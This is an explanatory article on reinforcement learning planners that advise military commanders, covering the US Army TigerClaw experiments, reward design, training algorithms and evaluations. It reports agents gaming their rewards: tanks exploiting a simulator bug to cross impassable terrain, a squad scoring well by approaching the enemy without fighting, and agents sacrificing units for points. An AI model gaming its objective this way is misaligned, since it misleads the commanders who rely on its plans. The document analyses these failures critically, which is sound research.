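# Reinforcement learning planners that work alongside a human commander in real time

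## What it means for a planner to work alongside a commander

A reinforcement learning planner for command decisions is a program that has learned, by trial and error in simulated battles, which actions tend to lead to a good result. Some designers want the planner to fight the battle by itself, while others want it to advise a human commander. As an adviser, it follows an operation as it unfolds and proposes what to do next, and the commander, who has the authority and is responsible for the outcome, decides. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory described the advisory version this way in 2021. Most of the work since then is military, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

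*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a planner could work alongside a commander with a fictional scenario. Major Mahomes is moving with a unit when the enemy jams all communications earlier than expected and opens fire on what looks like the whole corridor ahead. The major's planning software can now use only on-board sensors. It places the attack about six kilometres to the north-north-east, over an area at least 20 kilometres wide, and marks possible fire more than 30 kilometres away to the east and south. It flags the current plan as a poor way to meet the mission's objectives and ranks three alternatives by expected success.

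The major sets aside the third plan, which has a much lower chance of success, and asks for the main difference between the other two. Plan Alpha is a cautious attack to the north. It would achieve only some of the mission's goals, with slightly higher expected casualties, but every unit probably has it near the top of its own list, so the force could stay coordinated without communicating. Plan Bravo sends units north, east and south. It would achieve all the goals if it worked, but a battalion far to the west probably lacks the information its software would need to suggest Bravo. Then a captain in another company gets a small message through the jamming to that battalion. Bravo's estimated chance of success rises, and the major adjusts the unit's part in the plan and gives the order.

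McDowell and colleagues wrote the story to stir the imagination, and it is evidence only of what they would like to build. They don't specify which kinds of AI the software contains; a planner trained by reinforcement learning could be one component among several. In the story, the software monitors events, forecasts outcomes and ranks the options, while the major asks questions, weighs and amends the options, and gives the orders. A captain's initiative settles the choice, though the first ranking on the major's screen did not reflect it.

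### Command, plans and intent

McDowell and colleagues follow Army usage, in which command is the authoritative act of making decisions and ordering action, and control is monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and information. "Command and control" covers both, as well as the people, procedures, networks and command posts through which a commander directs forces.

A commander chooses between courses of action, which are candidate plans for which units do what, where and when. Before a battle, the commander and staff prepare a few of these by hand. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) gives the usual reason for wanting a machine's help at this stage, which is that the time available before the battle determines how many candidates the staff can consider. Once the operation is running, the plan changes through branches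 and sequels. Branches are contingency options built into the plan, and sequels are operations that follow from its possible outcomes, such as a counteroffensive after a successful defence. A real-time planner works mostly on branches and sequels, including ones that nobody wrote down beforehand.

The commander's intent takes precedence over the plan. It states the operation's purpose, the desired end state and the acceptable risk. Its use dates from when armies outgrew their means of communication. McDowell and colleagues credit Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal, as one of the reformers who trained officers to work from it. A subordinate who knows the intent can depart from a plan that no longer fits. A planner that proposes changes in mid-battle also needs the intent, because the new plan can no longer be judged against the old one.

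### The decision problem that the planner learns to solve

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose results are partly a matter of chance. It has five parts:

- a set of states s, each a complete description of the situation at one moment (positions, losses, ammunition, weather);
- a set of actions a, such as moving a company or calling for artillery;
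- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), the score that the learner earns for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The learner tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step t onwards, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

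Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ  (k = 0, 1, 2, …)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Major Mahomes's plan Alpha earns 6 points after five steps and plan Bravo earns 10 points after fifteen. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Alpha is worth 6 × 0.9⁵, about 3.5, and Bravo is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁵, about 2.1. With γ = 0.99, Alpha is worth about 5.7 and Bravo about 8.6, so Bravo now ranks higher. By choosing γ, an engineer decides how heavily the planner weights later rewards. In one experiment by Boron and Darken, the choice of discount factor determined which principles of war the trained units' behaviour followed.

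A policy π is the rule that the learner ends up with. It gives an action, or a probability π(a | s) for each action, in every state. The value of a state is the return that the learner can expect from there if it keeps following the policy, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]. Values in neighbouring states constrain each other:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the inner sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a situation is worth what the next action earns plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. Many learning algorithms exploit this relation, since it allows them to correct an estimate after a single step without waiting for the battle to end. The learner does not need to know P. It plays, sees what happens, and shifts its policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, over what *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents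 for Command and Control* puts at millions of simulated games.

Command fits this scheme badly in two ways. No commander sees the full state, because the enemy hides and sensors fail, so the policy has to work from partial observations and some memory of earlier ones. The second problem is specific to advisory systems, where the commander can refuse the action the policy selects. The textbook process assumes that this action is always carried out, and V(s) is an average over futures in which the policy also makes every later choice. If a commander takes the first recommendation and refuses the second, the estimate that made the first look attractive no longer applies, even if the planner learned its task perfectly.

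### "In tandem with the commander"

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) proposed a real-time decision-making and planning system, built on the reinforcement learning formalism, that could operate "in tandem with the commander". In the laboratory's project report, *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) wanted the planner to develop detailed plans before combat and to generate plans and suggestions in real time during an operation. They expected future battles to move too fast for a human staff using largely manual methods to follow, and they wanted commanders to be able to use brief "windows of superiority" before these closed. One of the project's three research questions was how human intervention affects such a system.

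Goecks and colleagues define their proposal by contrast with an air defence system from the year before. *Alpha C2* (Fu, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes an intelligent air defence commander that is, in the words of its subtitle, "independent of human decision-making". Fu, Fan and colleagues wanted a system with the skill of excellent human commanders and more agility and stability than any human. According to Goecks and colleagues, the agent trained in a digital battlefield built on a commercial game engine, against attackers whose routes and formations were either fixed or random, and won more often than human experts in both conditions.

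The two ideas are opposites in principle, but the early experiments were much more alike. The Army group's first experiments, in a simulated brigade battle known as TigerClaw, also trained an "artificial commander" that directed the whole friendly force alone, with no human to accept or refuse its proposals. The difference between the projects in 2021 was their intended use. A win rate from either project measures how well the program plays. It doesn't show whether a commander who receives the program's advice makes better decisions than one who does not.

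Such software can fill four roles. First, it can propose plans before an operation, when the staff has hours or days to consider them and can reject them all. Second, it can propose changes during an operation, as in the Mahomes story, where time is short and the old plan keeps running while the commander thinks. Third, it can carry out orders that a person has approved, working out the detailed movements itself. Narayanan and colleagues include this role in their vision for 2035, in which the system also issues detailed commands to robotic vehicles. Goecks and colleagues see a similar split in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI beat an experienced fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. In their view, pilots could keep the high-level strategy and leave the tedious low-level tactics to the machine. Fourth, the software can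 act alone, as Alpha C2 does. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen) describes another such system, a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over forces in computer war games. Its makers confine it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

The same learned policy could serve in all four roles, but the arrangement around it differs. The two main arrangements are a human in the loop, where the system carries out nothing until a person approves it, and a human on the loop, where the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, overload or a broken radio link, the first system takes no new action, while the second goes ahead. A planner that only proposes changes during action has a human in the loop. Doing nothing can still do harm there, because the force carries on with a plan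 that may no longer fit the situation.

### Earlier systems and the cost of keeping them current

The idea of a machine advising a commander during a battle is older than its reinforcement learning version. CADET, a program that the US Army began to fund in 1996, took a brigade commander's rough sketch of a plan and broke each task into smaller ones. It assigned units, routes and times, estimated losses and fuel, and added likely enemy reactions and friendly counteractions as it went. In one test, officers graded schedules from CADET and from human staffs for the same five scenarios, without knowing which were which. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable. The human schedules took about 16 person-hours each, and CADET's took about 0.4, nearly all of it a retired officer's review and light editing. This was planning before action, but *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning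 in Military Operations* (2016), a paper on CADET, states a larger aim, "continuous re-planning during execution".

RAID, a DARPA programme that began in 2004, came closer to that aim. It tried to anticipate enemy plans and proposed friendly tactical actions as the fight developed. Game-solving algorithms were the most successful of the techniques it explored, and the Army and the Marine Corps later adopted technology from the programme. Deep Green, another DARPA project from the late 2000s, started with the commander, who sketched a plan. One component simulated the futures the plan might lead to, and another compared those futures with reports from the field and presented the most promising choices to the commander.

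CADET and RAID depended on a model of warfare that people had written by hand. Narayanan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on these programmes, grant that such models tend to produce effective results once complete, but new weapons and tactics are hard to add. In a rule-based system, each new rule can interact unexpectedly with the old ones. In an optimiser, someone has to enter the new element's relations to all the other variables by hand. In a game-solving system, the lists of legal moves and their effects grow more convoluted with each addition. The laboratory called building and maintaining such models "unaffordable", and cited this as a major reason for turning to reinforcement learning, in which a program would work out both the problem and its solution from experience, with little or no manual programming.

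Learning in a simulator saves only part of the work of preparing a planner for a new weapon. Nobody has to write down how to fight with the weapon, but somebody still has to add it to the simulator and describe what it does. Goecks and colleagues found no simulator that met their requirements without changes, so they adapted two. Retraining the planner also takes computing time.

### Games and command tasks

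The Army laboratory was confident in the method because trained agents had recently played games, above all *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*, at the level of the best humans. In a study for the US Air Force, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined how far that confidence should carry over to military command. The study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), rated ten games and ten command tasks on ten characteristics that make a decision problem hard, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The typical game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics and the typical command task had 9. Across all the ratings, 30 percent of those for games were above zero, compared with 93 percent of those for command tasks.

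The ratings for two games and two command tasks serve as examples. Sensor management here means controlling the radar and other sensors aboard an airborne warning aircraft, and the Army planning process is the sequence of steps a headquarters follows to produce an order.

| What makes the problem hard | Chess | *StarCraft II* | Sensor management | Army planning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tempo | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
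| Changing environment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Many states and actions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to split into parts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Scarce data | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Incomplete information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High stakes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

*StarCraft II* is one of the better stand-ins for command tasks. It has five of the ten characteristics, hides about as much information as sensor management does, and moves faster than any of the command tasks. On the RAND scale, a 4 for tempo means responses within seconds and a 3 means minutes, as in air and missile defence. The size of a problem is no great obstacle, because planners can ignore much of the detail. For example, someone who plans a cruise missile's flight only has to set waypoints.

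Games suit reinforcement learning in ways that military planning does not. A game can serve as its own simulator and supply endless practice, whereas the task of locating missing personnel has no simulator and only dozens of past cases. A game also comes with a definition of winning. The rules of *StarCraft II* stay fixed, while rules of engagement, enemy dispositions and the commander's guidance keep changing. This last difference weakens the laboratory's case for learning, because the laboratory wanted planners that could cope with an endless stream of new elements, and the games that had made reinforcement learning look promising contain no such stream.

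The ratings are rough. According to the second volume of the study by Walsh and colleagues, two team members rated each game, but only one officer with experience of the job rated each command task, so the team could not check whether another officer would have agreed. A one-point gap between two entries therefore means little. The overall pattern is more reliable. If only ratings of 2 or more count, the shares are 28 percent for games and 70 percent for command tasks. The comparison is about the tasks, so progress in AI since 2021 does not change it. As an interim step, Walsh and colleagues suggest that the Air Force start with command tasks that have fewer of these difficulties, or form human-machine teams in which AI handles only the subtasks that suit it. An advisory planner fits the second suggestion.

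### What is in use in late 2026

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the US Army in 2021 had no partly autonomous, AI-based command tool that could keep pace with fast operations. Its planners used simple aids for analysing terrain and software for recording decisions. AI-assisted command has since moved into regular trials. Capstone 2025, an exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, tested a range of battle management functions with forces from across the US military and its allies (DefenseScoop, *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management*, 2025). The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which led the exercise, also takes part in the DASH experiments. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes these as human-machine teaming, in which software does the heavy data processing and operators make the decisions. The Army has also commissioned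 a new command platform, Next Generation C2.

Public statements about the trials are vague on the algorithms. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, spoke of "AI and machine learning", which could cover anything from a language model to a program that sorts radar tracks. Few published systems contain a planner trained by reinforcement learning, and the clear cases here, the Army laboratory's agents and Alpha C2, are research prototypes tested in simulation. Newer prototypes do not all rely on reinforcement learning. COA-GPT, from two members of the Army group, generates courses of action with a large language model, and *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a research framework for small-unit planning, lists reinforcement learning as one way to search for a plan and recommend it to the leader. An officer who takes a machine's advice in an exercise today may well be using some other kind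 of program. Findings from such exercises about trust, workload or haste can still apply to a reinforcement learning planner, but the exercises do not test the quality of its plans.

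## Training the planner in a simulated battle

*IFPV* (2026), which presents a framework for generating and checking operational plans, points out that reinforcement learning planners typically rely on states, actions and rewards that people have defined in advance. These definitions limit what a planner can learn, and several weaknesses of the Army laboratory's planners result from them.

The laboratory trained its planner in TigerClaw, a brigade-scale exercise that experts at the Army's career course for captains wrote. A friendly armoured task force must cross the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, and destroy the mechanised battalion defending it. The task force must then seize an objective called Lion so that the division's main force can pass through to the east.

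### One battle in two simulators

Goecks and colleagues built one version of TigerClaw in *StarCraft II*. They drew a desert map in the game's editor, with an impassable riverbed and a few crossings, and turned the game's science-fiction units into military ones. A "siege tank" became a company of Abrams tanks, and the Banshee aircraft represented combat aviation. The team took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the exercise's operations order. They estimated how much damage each unit could deal and absorb, and aimed for a fight that would challenge both sides. The balance of forces is therefore partly a design choice, and an agent's losses in the game do not predict real losses.

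The other version ran in OpSim, a military simulator from Cole Engineering Services. OpSim connects to the Army's command software and tracks fuel, ammunition and what each unit's sensors can detect. Its makers designed it to compare plans officers had drawn up, so the laboratory had to add an interface that let a learning program give orders.

| | *StarCraft II* version | OpSim version |
|---|---|---|
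| Observations | 20 map images of 64 × 64 points, plus 13 other numbers | 17 numbers per unit, such as position, damage, fuel and enemies detected |
| Actions | Select units, move, attack, patrol, do nothing | 12 simple orders, such as move left, halt, fire or call for artillery |
| Reward | +10 for each unit that crosses the wadi and each enemy unit destroyed; −10 for each retreat across it and each own unit lost | +1 for an enemy unit destroyed, +0.5 for one damaged; the same amounts off for own units; −0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
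| Training | 8,000 battles | 212,000 battles in 44 hours |
| Compared with | One human player; random orders | A commander program that follows written rules |

Training takes so many battles that the simulator must be fast. With 35 parallel workers, *StarCraft II* produced 12,800 battles a day, or 8 million training steps. Goecks and colleagues found this too slow, since their agents needed more than 40 million steps to do well. At that rate, one training run takes more than five days, and every change to the reward or the map requires another run.

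### What goes in and what comes out

In the *StarCraft II* version, a neural network processes the map images much as an image-recognition program would and combines them with the other numbers. Both versions have a memory component, so the agent can account for an enemy unit that was visible a minute ago but has since disappeared behind a hill.

Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute argues in *AGAMOTTO* that training on screen images is no use in a live operation, because a simulator's screen is a poor substitute for the underlying combat simulation. This objection does not apply to the OpSim agents, which receive lists of numbers. Corbett's own squad-level agents receive only their own coordinates and those of the objective. Training them therefore takes little computation, but they can learn the terrain only by bumping into it, and they have no input that would show a second enemy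 squad.

The outputs are harder to keep small. An order in *StarCraft II* specifies a unit, an action and a place, and a map of 256 × 256 points offers 65,536 places. The first agents chose from a coarser grid of 64 × 64. The laboratory later cut the choices much further, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* describes the scheme in full. The program divides the friendly force into five groups: aviation, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and tanks. It goes through the groups in turn, and each either does nothing or attacks towards the centre of one of nine map areas, engaging any enemy within range on the way. Each group therefore has 10 choices, and the five together have 100,000 combinations, compared with about 10²⁴ if each group could target any single point.

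Cutting the choices from 65,000 to 10 makes learning possible. An untrained agent picks its orders at random, so it soon finds a useful one among 10, but among 65,000 it could go through many battles without ever sending the tanks anywhere useful.

This would limit a commander planning a river crossing. All the tanks go to the same place, so the planner cannot propose that half of them fix the enemy at one bridge while the rest cross at another. It cannot order a withdrawal without a fight, or specify which bridge to use. The TigerClaw map in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) has four bridges. If the nine areas divide the map evenly, two of these bridges fall within the same area, and a group sent across the river heads for the middle of an area on the far side. The game's route-finding then picks the crossing. For the same paper, the researchers commented on a draft plan as a commander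 might, asking that only the scout unit control the northernmost bridge and that the other ground units split and advance on the two enemy artillery positions. The ten-choice planner cannot express that plan, however long it trains.

Another way to restrict the planner is an action mask, which removes forbidden or impossible actions before the planner chooses. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with OpSim, used one to stop units from firing before they had properly acquired a target. This mask removed only an illegal action, so the commander lost no usable options, whereas a coarse grid removes legal and sensible orders along with the bad ones.

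### The actor and the critic

The TigerClaw agents learned with actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy, called the actor, alongside an estimate of the value V(s), called the critic. A single neural network often outputs both. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters and usually written together as θ.

The actor improves by following the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

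J(θ) is the average return that the policy earns with parameters θ. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. E means an average over many simulated battles, and the sum runs over the time steps t of each battle. π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to the order aₜ it actually issued in situation sₜ. Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better or worse that order turned out than the critic had expected. In its simplest form it is

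Aₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

that is, the reward just earned, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. An order with a positive advantage becomes more probable in similar situations, and one with a negative advantage less so. The logarithm corrects for how often the agent tries each order. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rarely tried order counts for more on the few occasions when it comes up.

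In an invented example, the critic values the situation west of the wadi at 40 points and the agent orders the tanks forward. One company gets across, which earns 10 points, and the critic values the new situation at 35. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 10 + 34.65 − 40 = 4.65, and the order becomes a little more likely. If the company is instead destroyed at the crossing, which loses 10 points, and the critic still values the new situation at 35, the advantage is −10 + 34.65 − 40 = −15.35, and the order becomes much less likely. The critic also uses these figures to move its estimate for the old situation towards rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁), so that the difference between the two is smaller next time.

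The *StarCraft II* agents used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Many copies of the agent fight separate battles at once, and each sends its corrections to a shared set of parameters whenever it has some ready. The OpSim agents used A2C, a synchronous version of the same method. Running many copies saves time, and the corrections are more varied than those from a single battle because the copies are in different situations at any one moment.

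Actor-critic training can go wrong when one lucky batch of battles pushes the policy too far. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, limits the size of each change. It compares the new probability of an order with the old one through the ratio ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), and maximises

E[ min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number that the engineer picks. With ε = 0.2, an order that had a probability of 10 percent and turned out well brings no further gain in the formula once its probability passes 12 percent. To go higher, the agent has to fight new battles and find that the order still works.

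*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, mainly a study of corrupted inputs, also reports results for agents trained with both algorithms. On TigerClaw, the PPO agent earned clearly more reward after about 134,000 battles than the A3C agent did after about 376,000. One trained agent per algorithm is too few to show which algorithm is better in general, but the difference suggests that the A3C results from the first years understate what reinforcement learning can do in this scenario.

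### From random movement to a plan

Park and colleagues watched recordings of an OpSim agent at four points in its training, which ran for two weeks on 100 parallel workers. At the start, its units wandered in all directions. After 30,000 battles, it had learned to attack with the Apache helicopters, but its ground units still failed to reach their objectives. After 420,000, it called in artillery to support an armoured company. After about 950,000, it sent an armoured company along a northern route, hidden from the enemy, to destroy the artillery there early. The officers' own plan had not used that route.

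The plan could help a commander even if they don't adopt it, because it points to a gap in the enemy's defences. Park and colleagues also see the agent as a way to find and repair weak spots in a plan for the enemy force. However, they had set it against a single enemy plan, which people had written and which did not adapt as the agent learned. An opponent who noticed the northern move might block it. The researchers had started to train both sides at once, but each side's policy then keeps changing in response to the other's, which makes the results hard to analyse. They evaluated the finished agent in 10 runs, with a friendly force that they had deliberately made stronger than the enemy.

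### Against people and against written rules

Goecks and colleagues concluded from the first experiments that trained agents could "outperform significantly both human and doctrine-based baselines". The comparison with humans comes from the *StarCraft II* version. The researchers ran the trained A3C agent 100 times and compared it with one human player, who fought 10 battles against the game's built-in opponent, a program that follows hand-written rules. The agent's average reward was slightly higher than the player's, and it lost fewer units.

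Ten games by one person are very little evidence. They measure that player's skill at the game, and an average over ten battles is too uncertain to show a slight difference. The agent's 100 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are more like replays of one battle than 100 different battles. *StarCraft II* is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich note, and chance enters TigerClaw mainly through the speed of the weapons.

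The laboratory's own later work reversed the result. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, trained A3C agents for about 112,000 battles, fourteen times as many as before. These were the average losses:

| | Own units lost | Enemy units destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Plain A3C, with map image | 13.57 | 15.02 |
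| Plain A3C, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 |
| A3C with curriculum, with map image | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| A3C with curriculum, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 |

Goecks and Waytowich give the friendly force 16 units and the enemy 17. If the forces were the same in 2022, the human destroyed all 17 enemy units and lost about three, while the plain agents lost most of their own. A better human player or differences between the two set-ups could explain the change since 2021. Either way, the claim to have beaten a human does not hold for TigerClaw in general.

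The curriculum in the table makes a hard task easier at first. The researchers recorded a human playing the battle, replayed those moves up to about 95 percent of the way through, and let the agent play the last few steps. Once the agent had finished at least 50 battles with a score similar to the human's, they moved the starting point back by 20 percent of the battle, and so on until the agent was playing from the beginning. With the map image, the curriculum cut the agent's losses almost to the human level. The agent still destroyed about four fewer enemy units than the human, and it flew its aviation more than three times as far without penalty, because the reward did not count fuel. The method also partly gives up the original aim of learning without any human knowledge of the task.

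In 2024, Goecks and Waytowich ran 15 trials with a human expert for comparison with plans from a large language model. The expert again had the best average score, with the fewest friendly losses and the most enemy losses. The language model had no training on TigerClaw, but its plans scored higher on average than the 2022 agents. Its plans also led to more friendly losses than the agents had, probably because each unit followed a single order from start to finish.

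The OpSim result is stronger. Goecks and colleagues compared the trained agent, over 100 runs, with a commander program whose rules military experts had written from doctrine. Under the learned policy, average friendly losses fell from about 4 units to 0.4, and enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent fought only with its armoured and mechanised infantry companies and kept the vulnerable units out of contact. Narayanan and colleagues had reported a similar drop in losses, from about 4 to 0.5, in an earlier training run of 175,000 battles, so the improvement appeared in more than one run.

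The comparison still favored the agent, which had practiced this one battle 212,000 times, while rules drawn from doctrine have to work in many battles. The result shows that training can find a much better way to fight a known battle than general rules do, at least in that simulator. A tougher test would compare the agent with a staff that had studied the same enemy plan in the same simulator for a few days, or have the enemy change its plan.

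### Tanks that crossed impassable ground

In their early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that an agent was exploiting a flaw in the simulator to drive armour across terrain that should have been impassable. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, whether it is a clever manoeuvre or the use of a programming error. The scenario is difficult largely because tanks have to get over a riverbed at a few crossings, so an agent that can drive through obstacles is solving a different and much easier problem.

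Such errors are hard to spot during training because the reward curve still rises. People usually find them afterwards, when they look closely at what the units do. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* that the laboratory's agent exposed weaknesses in the design of the wargame simulator and so helped to strengthen it.

Obvious simulator errors are the least dangerous to a commander who takes advice from such a planner, because any officer would notice a route through a cliff. A subtler error, such as a simulated sensor range that is slightly too short, could make a concealed approach look safe. The planner's forecast would not reveal the error, because the forecast comes from training in the same simulator. The northern route in Park and colleagues' experiment might be a real discovery or might result partly from such an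 error, and the reward alone is not enough to tell which. Somebody has to watch the replay, work out why the plan succeeds and judge whether that reason would hold on real ground. Testing the plan in a second simulator with different code would also help. An action mask is only a partial remedy, because it blocks only the loopholes that somebody already knows about.

### Learned managers and scripted units

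Splitting the work between levels also keeps the learning problem small. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a high-level policy picks one of three low-level policies to steer each aircraft. The paper calls the high-level policy the "commander", although no person is involved.

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) puts a learned policy above hand-written scripts. The simulator, Atlatl, is a simple wargame on a board of hexagons, here 10 by 10, with six or nine units on each side. Each learned manager directs three units and picks one of 49 objective areas for them. The scripts move the units there, attack any enemy that comes within range on the way, and fight inside the area. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived. Black and Darken trained it with a deep Q-network,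 an algorithm with no separate actor. The network estimates the return of each of the 49 choices and, once trained, picks the one with the highest estimate.

They compared this hybrid with a fully scripted side and with a side on which a learned policy moved every unit. All three played against the same scripted opponent, for 100,000 games in each of five training set-ups. The score is a side's points for damage and for holding towns, minus its opponent's. On average the hybrid scored 490, the scripted side −0.9 and the purely learned side −603. For scale, a side that holds the only town on the board for half the game earns 480 points. The hybrid beat the scripted side in all five set-ups, by about 130 to more than 700 points.

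The gain over the scripts is convincing for the narrow conditions tested. Each manager trained on a cycle of only ten scenarios, and the tests used the same scenarios and the same opponent. The purely learned side's poor score is less informative, because Black and Darken expected it. Their earlier agents of that type had succeeded on boards of up to 5 × 5, and this one faced a much larger problem with the same 10 million training steps as the managers. All of the agents were still improving when training ended.

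Apart from the score, the division of labour is useful in an advisory planner because it produces orders that a commander can read, question and refuse, such as "Take these three units to that area". A commander can't do this with a stream of single moves. The later TigerClaw agents, with their five groups and nine areas, have the same advantage and the same loss of detail.

Black and Darken also make a general statement that conflicts with the claims for TigerClaw. They write that in combat simulations for wargaming, reinforcement learning "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents", and that it works in small settings but often does poorly in larger ones. The studies they cite for this come largely from their own circle at the Naval Postgraduate School. Taken literally, the statement is too strong, because the OpSim agent did beat a hard-coded commander. But it did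 so in one battle, with fixed forces on fixed terrain, which is the sort of confined setting where Black and Darken would expect learning to work. Their claim about human opponents is better supported, since the human did better in the Army laboratory's own tests in 2022 and 2024.

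## Turning the commander's intent into an objective

The TigerClaw agents received only a reward, not the commander's intent. An officer who reads a statement of intent infers much that it leaves out. Nobody does this for a reward function, so it counts only what its designers include, with each term counted in proportion to its weight.

Goecks and colleagues trained agents that would sacrifice units if that led to a higher score at the end of the battle, and they saw that a human commander might find this unacceptable. The reward already penalized losses, but it also gave points for other goals, which they said made the penalty "non-trivial to balance in practice". They suggested adding further terms from the commander's intent. The weights they list cover the crossing and the losses on both sides, but not whether enough of the task force stays intact to hold Objective Lion while the division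 passes through.

### The price of a lost unit

An invented example shows how much a single weight decides. Suppose that each unit earns the crossing points separately and that the planner can choose between two plans. Plan A gets six units across the wadi, destroys eight enemy units and loses five of its own. Plan B gets four across, destroys five and loses one. With TigerClaw's weights of 10 points for each of these events, the totals are:

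Plan A: 60 + 80 − 50 = 90

Plan B: 40 + 50 − 10 = 80

Training therefore favours Plan A. If the penalty for each lost unit is w points instead of 10, Plan A scores 140 − 5w and Plan B scores 90 − w. The two scores are equal at w = 12.5, and Plan B scores higher for any larger w.

Whoever set the weight at 10 decided that two more crossings and three more destroyed enemy units are worth losing four more units. Many units in TigerClaw represent whole companies, so this decision concerns many lives. The person may not have noticed making it, since they only typed the same round number several times. Unless commanders set the weight themselves, accepting the planner's first choice means accepting someone else's judgement about these losses.

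The OpSim weights also penalise time. A unit that spends ten steps ten kilometres from its goal incurs a 1-point penalty, the same as for a destroyed unit. If a destroyed unit stops incurring the distance penalty, a long wait can lower the score more than a quick loss. The OpSim agent kept its losses very low, so the weights did not lead it to favour quick losses in that battle, but they could in one where caution takes longer.

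The penalty for losing a unit can depend on the score instead of being a fixed number of points. In Black and Darken's wargame experiments, each manager's reward is its accumulated score multiplied by the fraction of its force's strength that survives. Applied to the invented plans, with TigerClaw's 16 friendly units, this gives Plan A 90 × 11/16, about 62, and Plan B 80 × 15/16, or 75. This reverses their ranking, although no weight has changed. Each lost unit now removes a share of the accumulated score, so losses reduce the reward more when the battle is going well. Black and Darken also added an end-of-game bonus, which they found discouraged units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. The score ignores what would happen after that turn, but a commander would still be responsible for the surviving force.

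Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) made a judgement of this kind openly in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of simulated air combat. They tried penalising the aircraft hit by friendly fire as well as the one that fired. This reduced friendly fire but notably increased draws, and they kept the penalty on the shooter alone because accepting the risk gave better combat results. That choice is reasonable for a simulation, but in an operation the acceptable risk to one's own pilots is part of the commander's intent. The reward for their high-level policy, which assigns targets, omits friendly fire altogether, and leaving an outcome out of a reward function means treating it as if it did not matter.

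### Points for progress

Victories are rare early in training, so designers often add small rewards for signs of progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can distort the objective further. The squad in *AGAMOTTO* had to attack and destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers. It earned 5 points for wiping out the enemy, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and it lost 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. After nearly four hours of training, the reward had levelled off, averaging 7.75 points, but the squad was killing nobody. Without kills, it could earn points only by approaching the enemy, so the score must have come from that.

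Corbett tried four variations. The squad killed enemies in only one of them, which averaged 2.04 points, while the variation with the highest average, 8.66, had no kills. Anyone who watched only the reward curve would have concluded that training was going well. He suspects that training had settled on a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves. The discount factor of 0.99 supports his explanation, because it makes even an endless series of approach points worth only 0.002 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 points. That is less than a single kill, so a squad within range would have done better to shoot.

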